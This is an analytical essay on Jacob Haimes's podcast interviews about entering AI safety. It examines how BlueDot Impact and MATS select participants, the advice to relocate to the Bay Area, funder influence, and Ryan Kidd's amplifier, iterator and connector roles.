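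Haimes attributes the closure to a lack of funding, but in *Podcast interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park* he doesn't say why every grant-maker refused. They may have disliked the strategy, doubted the team or preferred other applicants.

All three founders of StakeOut.AI had other roles by the time the interviews came out, so its closure did not necessarily end anyone's career. But it did remove jobs or volunteer positions that the organization might have offered to others. Asymmetric could raise money from investors because it sells a service, and PauseAI can do a lot with volunteers. A small advocacy group that wants to pay its staff usually needs donors, and AI safety has few.

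Haimes wrote that the 2024 winter AI Safety Camp, a field-building programme, had made the interviews possible. His own proposal to the camp seems not to have led to anything.

### Who gets a hearing

In an aside recorded for the Petillo episode, Haimes argues that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism tend to exclude people. Their members value certain long texts and use unfamiliar terms for ideas that already have names. Newcomers who haven't done the reading can easily say the wrong thing, and then others stop listening. Haimes thinks this leads almost everyone who wants to enter AI safety to believe they must change to be of any value. He considers that belief false and says that a field whose members have all read the same things is "a recipe for failure".

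Majid's urge to explain away her security career is one example of what he means. But Cizem found AI safety through an effective altruism course and Petillo found it through LessWrong, so the communities that put some people off have also brought people in. We can't learn how many people left from interviews with those who stayed.

Haimes refers listeners to his 2024 interview with Igor Krawczuk for a fuller version of the criticism. He has also devoted an episode to the philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes the singularity hypothesis, one of the field's most influential arguments. On this show, at least, guests don't have to accept the usual case for AI safety.

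### Who becomes a guest

Haimes chooses the guests, and many come from his own network. He met Majid and Cizem through BlueDot, where he led discussion groups. Remmelt Ellen, his first guest, recommended Petillo. The episode list describes Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot as a "good friend". BlueDot and AI Safety Camp come up often in the guests' stories, but with guests chosen this way, that is poor evidence that the two programmes work better than others.

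Nearly all the guests had also found a place in the field before they appeared on the show. Haimes introduces them as founders, analysts, researchers or team leaders. There is no obvious reason for the show to feature someone who took the same course as Majid and went to the same kind of events but is still investigating hacks for a large firm. Without such people, listeners can learn which routes are possible but not how likely each is to work.

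Guests who succeeded may not know why. Majid learned of Haimes's recommendation only because he was also the one interviewing her. Other guests may owe as much to recommendations they never heard about. If so, their accounts give too much credit to the courses, events and applications they remember.

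## Who gets support: the interviews with BlueDot Impact and MATS

Two of Haimes's guests help decide who gets the courses, contacts and recommendations that other guests describe. Li-Lian Ang, BlueDot Impact's first employee, came on the show in September 2025, and Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, came on in February 2026. Kidd's episode, *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd*, is the show's most direct discussion of entering the field. Haimes pressed him on several points, drawing partly on his own experience.

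BlueDot takes in far more people than MATS. It began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and taught its first 400 course participants in 2022. By late 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken its free online courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. The MATS pilot had five participants, all chosen from an early Cambridge course, and Kidd was one of them. MATS had 446 alumni in January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd says MATS accepts about 7% of applicants.

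What happens to people afterwards is harder to establish. When it had trained about 7,000 people, BlueDot Impact said in a recruitment profile that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, that is about 3% to 13%. The figure leaves out graduates with jobs elsewhere in the field and includes people who would have been hired without the course. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS alumni work at nearly every AI safety organisation, but that doesn't show what share of alumni found work in the field either.

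Both programmes also favour certain kinds of work. Ang (2026) notes in *What even is a generalist?* that most fellowships support technical researchers or policy people, and only a handful support anyone else.

### Moving to the Bay Area

Kidd thinks anyone in the US who wants a technical AI safety job should move to the San Francisco Bay Area, much as actors go to Los Angeles. People who work in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London get to know one another and hear a lot that nobody publishes, sometimes because an honest opinion would look bad in public.

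His own career fits this advice. He did a physics PhD in Australia, which he almost didn't finish, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He then joined the MATS pilot and visited Berkeley, where he met the organisers and told them how he would improve the programme. They invited him to help run the next round. As mentors, he chose researchers whose writing had influenced him and people around the office where he spent his time.

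Moving doesn't guarantee a job, though. Kidd recalls that "everyone" came to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, and very few got jobs. Moving is also expensive. He mentions career-transition grants from Coefficient Giving, the kind Haimes had applied for without success.

Haimes, who lives in Colorado and works for remote organisations, asked whether people who can't or won't move are out of luck. Kidd suggested spending about three months on a programme in Berkeley or London, then going home with many of the contacts and perhaps starting a local group. For people who can't do that, he recommended BlueDot and SPAR, a remote programme in which newcomers do research under a supervisor. But he doubted that online programmes could offer the same benefits, and used rough arithmetic to explain why.

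If Kidd attended an online careers fair for SPAR and met all 300 participants, he would make 300 new connections. If those 300 people instead came to the Bay Area and each met a thousand others, they would make 300,000.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because it counts one experienced person online but a thousand in person. If the same thousand people came to the online fair and met all 300 participants, that would also make 300,000 connections. The participants could also meet one another online, adding up to 44,850 more. A newcomer on a three-month visit would need to meet about 15 people every working day to reach a thousand.

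Kidd still has a good point that experienced researchers are unlikely to spend weeks in online meetings with newcomers, but may well talk to whoever is next to them at lunch. He said that an online equivalent would need their participation, which is hard to get. But a newcomer probably needs the attention of only a few such people. Haimes got it through a hackathon, and Zainab Majid through an online course and the project that followed. Kidd gave no figures on how people who move fare compared with similar people who stay, so it is hard to say how much the move itself helps.

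In a July 2026 post, *We need more local AI safety hubs*, Ang writes about people who stay where they live. Some of the BlueDot graduates she advises have a family or a mortgage, and others want to help their own country. She suggests that they start a hub. Two students in Buenos Aires started one in a room borrowed from a professor, and their group now has 16 volunteers and over 250 members. It has also helped people get into MATS and other selective programmes, so some members still go abroad.

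BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and has added in-person programmes to its online courses, so it seems to agree with Kidd about the value of being there.

### Selecting a few

Haimes objected more generally that the field's programmes reach as many people as possible, then support the strongest. The rest have been persuaded that AI is a serious problem they should work on, but many have no way to do it. Haimes gave himself as an example.

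Kidd replied that MATS chooses the people who can soonest lead research or build organisations, rather than those it could improve the most, because leaders and founders can then support others. MATS would therefore prefer an applicant who is nearly ready to run a team over one who would learn more but need years to get there. Some fellows have mentored at AI Safety Camp or SPAR during the programme or soon after it.

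To choose its fellows, MATS uses what Kidd calls a "chain of trust", in which each group picks the next:

1. **Advisers.** MATS asks a committee of experts which researchers would make good mentors. For the coming summer's programme, 30 advisers reviewed 275 mentor applications.
2. **Mentors.** MATS accepted about the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. Staff decided on the rest, using past ratings for returning mentors and looking for neglected research topics among the new ones.
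3. **Fellows.** The mentors choose their own fellows, with some input from MATS. Some use a coding test. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, sets a task that takes about ten hours.

MATS rejected about 80% of the mentor applicants and accepted roughly 55. Around 27 of those accepted were in the top tenth. The rest came from a middle group of about 137 people, of whom roughly one in five got in.

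The system is sensible if nobody can judge every kind of research, but it gives the committee of advisers a lot of influence. An able applicant whose interests match none of the chosen mentors' has nobody to pick them. MATS does check its choices against results, such as where alumni work, but Kidd said it asks the same committee which employers count as good. He admitted that this was imperfect and named other measures, including citations and the organisations that alumni have founded.

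Kidd believes MATS rarely rejects anyone really good, but it would have to follow the careers of the people it turned away to know that. He also said it is hard to tell what would have happened without MATS, and that selection matters more to its results than training does. If so, the success of its alumni is better evidence of whom it admits than of what a place would do for an average applicant.

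Kidd called mentorship the field's main bottleneck, yet MATS turns away at least 100, perhaps 150, prospective mentors he considers good enough. He passes their names to other programmes, which should help some of the applicants MATS rejects.

Kidd's reply to Haimes explains why MATS might be good for the field, but a rejected applicant still needs something to do. MATS accepts some remote participants and will pay for flights so that they can spend a week with the others. Kidd also pointed to openings for communicators and operations staff. BlueDot Impact now offers grants as well as courses. Its grants page lists up to $20,000 for small projects and between $20,000 and $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field. These grants are presumably competitive too, but applicants don't have to wait for an opening with an employer or mentor. That fits BlueDot Impact's *About this blog*,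 which advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve instead of the jobs on offer.

Other things besides rejection keep people out of AI safety. The notes to Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025) list exclusion, elitism and echo chambers among the common problems in the field that BlueDot tries to reduce. One chapter, about four minutes long, is called "Breaking Out of the AI Safety Mold". The reading list includes an essay on being welcoming and a post about belonging in effective altruism.

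Kidd also thinks the most common misconception about entering the field is that people must fit a particular mould. Some of his colleagues joined in their late fifties or early sixties after long careers elsewhere. Haimes agreed, and told listeners not to discount their own expertise. Both are probably right about backgrounds, but a programme open to people of many backgrounds can still reject 93% of applicants.

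Kidd's advice to someone who wants to enter the field was to stop worrying about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2027. He said the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 2033, which left time for a PhD or a job supporting Congress. He added that it arrives even later in half of all futures, and Haimes corrected him, saying that this was the view of half of all Metaculus predictors. A longer plan may well be better than a rushed one for someone who has just been rejected, but Kidd's advice depends on a forecast made before the rapid progress of 2026.

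### Following the funders

MATS began at a time when many new projects got money and few lasted. Kidd put its survival down partly to ordinary good management, such as having an HR department. He thought it mattered more that he had studied how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its funding decisions and then built a better version for MATS. The MATS committee of advisers came from the experts that Open Philanthropy consulted or would have consulted. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money.

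Haimes called this a red flag, or maybe an orange one, because it sounded to him as though MATS chose its mentors to please its funders. Kidd denied this. He said that in its early days MATS had talked more with the grant managers about which research they wanted to support, but that for at least two and a half years it had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving, which trusted its process. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, were more selective, he said, because they wanted to fill the gaps that Coefficient Giving had left.

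That answers who makes the decisions, but the funder could still have a subtler influence, since a committee modelled on its advisers will often agree with it without being asked to. This may be fine if they are the best judges available, but a researcher whose work they dislike could face the same opinions at MATS and at the field's largest funder.

MATS tries to leave room for unusual ideas. Kidd talked about making perhaps 20 "moonshot bets", and MATS mentors have worked on whether AI systems could be sentient and on how people might gradually lose influence to AI. Kidd also argued that most of the research MATS supports would be useful even if AI never threatened a catastrophe, because it makes AI systems more reliable.

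BlueDot has depended on the same funder. It says it raised $5 million in 2024, and Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a grant to it of about $4.98 million over two years. Nearly all the money BlueDot raised that year therefore probably came from Open Philanthropy. The grant is now a small part of the $71 million BlueDot has raised in total.

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving leaves very few good projects for other funders to pick up, which he called a strong claim. A few minutes later he said that many things should get funding and don't. Both can be true if funders have trouble recognising good projects. A researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a senior colleague, but someone starting an organisation has no such standard path. Kidd thinks founders need references and some early results, and that MATS alumni have done well partly because leading researchers will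 vouch for them. So a place at MATS also makes later support easier to get, and people who miss out on MATS may find that support harder to get. Partly to deal with this, Kidd advises Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety non-profits.

### Amplifiers, iterators and connectors

When Haimes asked what field-builders were missing, Kidd said "amplifiers", one of three types of worker he uses to describe what the field needs.

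| Type | What they do | Kidd's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifier | Manages and supports researchers, and knows enough to read their papers | Claire Short, a MATS alum who became a research manager there |
| Iterator | Develops and tests new hypotheses within an existing line of research | Kidd himself, as a PhD student in quantum physics |
| Connector | Starts new lines of research, often with ideas from other subjects | Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who draws on game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology |

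Kidd's evidence that amplifiers are in demand comes from a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers, mostly at technical AI safety organisations. He said amplifiers are the main hiring need at organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff, and almost as much in demand as iterators at larger ones. The survey was small and about 18 months old when he described it. It also provides little evidence about policy jobs like Su Cizem's, and Kidd named security and governance as the overhyped parts of the field. But the result makes sense, because an organisation with 10 to 30 staff is probably too big for its founders to manage everyone.

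The shortage of amplifiers is of limited help to beginners. Kidd compares amplifiers to technical program managers in the software industry, who may write little code but need to understand the engineers who do. He thinks people in a well-run team can pick up operations skills more easily than technical skills. He says many amplifiers, including himself, are researchers who burned out. Nobody yet runs a proper training programme for amplifiers, and relatively few MATS alumni have taken up the role.

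Haimes sees himself as an amplifier, which fits his job managing research projects at Apart. He suspected that people with technical training avoid support roles because operations has low status. He and Ang had compared experiences of telling people they worked in operations and watching their faces "deflate". Kidd's colleagues had reported the same reaction at an AI safety office.

Kidd didn't think the stigma had reduced the number of applicants. MATS had recently hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for its operations roles, a lower acceptance rate than the fellowship's. But Haimes was concerned specifically about people with a technical background who might make good amplifiers, and a large number of applications doesn't show that those people were applying.

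They agreed that the name "operations" was part of the problem. Kidd said people in effective altruism had for years used it for everything except research, so it covers both accounting and running a research team. He also blamed an "elitist academic culture" and podcasts that interview only researchers, though he said he might be overgeneralising. Haimes suggested a simpler reason for podcasts' focus on researchers, which is that a new paper gives the interviewer a ready-made subject. At MATS, operations staff give talks and comment on strategy, which Kidd thinks has earned them respect. They still earn less than technical staff because MATS pays market rates.

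Ang has the same complaint about "generalist". She divides the people who use the word into three groups. She thinks newcomers with broad skills should spend about their first 100 hours learning about the field and find ways to show how quickly they learn. People who already know the field but don't fit research or policy could manage research, run programmes or work in communications, roles that overlap with Kidd's amplifiers. Specialists bring experience rare inside AI safety, such as taking a company from 5 employees to 50. Most organisations in the field have fewer than 20 people and are less than five years old, so hardly anyone inside them has done that. Specialists probably have the best chance of getting in quickly, provided they can show they care about the problem.

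Haimes also asked whether the field was training too many iterators. A friend had compared it to training paralegals when there weren't enough lawyers. Kidd thought the comparison underrated iterators, who come up with their own hypotheses and need good judgement about research. The connectors and lab leaders he talks to say they have plenty of ideas but too few people to carry them out.

Those leaders want help with their own ideas, so they aren't neutral judges. Kidd acknowledged that others think all the current ideas will fail. He asked how they would recognise a good new idea, since their loose arguments against the existing ones could rule out almost anything. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that the current mix is right.

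### Learning to do research

The paralegal question came from Haimes's experience at work, where one or two MATS alumni had very good technical skills but were less rigorous than he wanted in forming a hypothesis, testing it and analysing the results. We can't learn much about the programme from one or two people out of hundreds. His sample may also have been unusual, if the alumni who were best at research had already gone to the big labs.

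Kidd first said that most of the impact would come from a few exceptional alumni and that MATS sometimes gets selection wrong. Then he noticed that he was "pushing blame aside" and turned to what MATS teaches.

Midway through the programme, each fellow writes a research plan that must explain what danger the work addresses and how the results would help. The plan counts heavily towards whether the fellow gets an extension, and MATS uses it later when employers ask whom to hire. MATS also runs workshops and seminars. In an older post, Kidd described a curriculum meant to develop breadth, depth and good reasoning about evidence.

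A plan is a reasonable test of whether someone can justify a project, but a weaker one of the skills Haimes found missing, which mostly show once the results come in. Kidd conceded that mentors differ a lot in how much they help with these skills, and that workshops can't make up for a poor mentor. He had read widely on how to teach research judgement and found no solid method. He thinks it helps most to keep coming up with hypotheses, testing them and finding out why they were wrong. The people he has seen succeed work very hard and keep going after failures.

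Haimes agreed and said this was why PhDs exist. He had made a similar argument when he started the podcast. MATS gives a small number of newcomers a few months of that kind of practice with a mentor, who may not be good at teaching.
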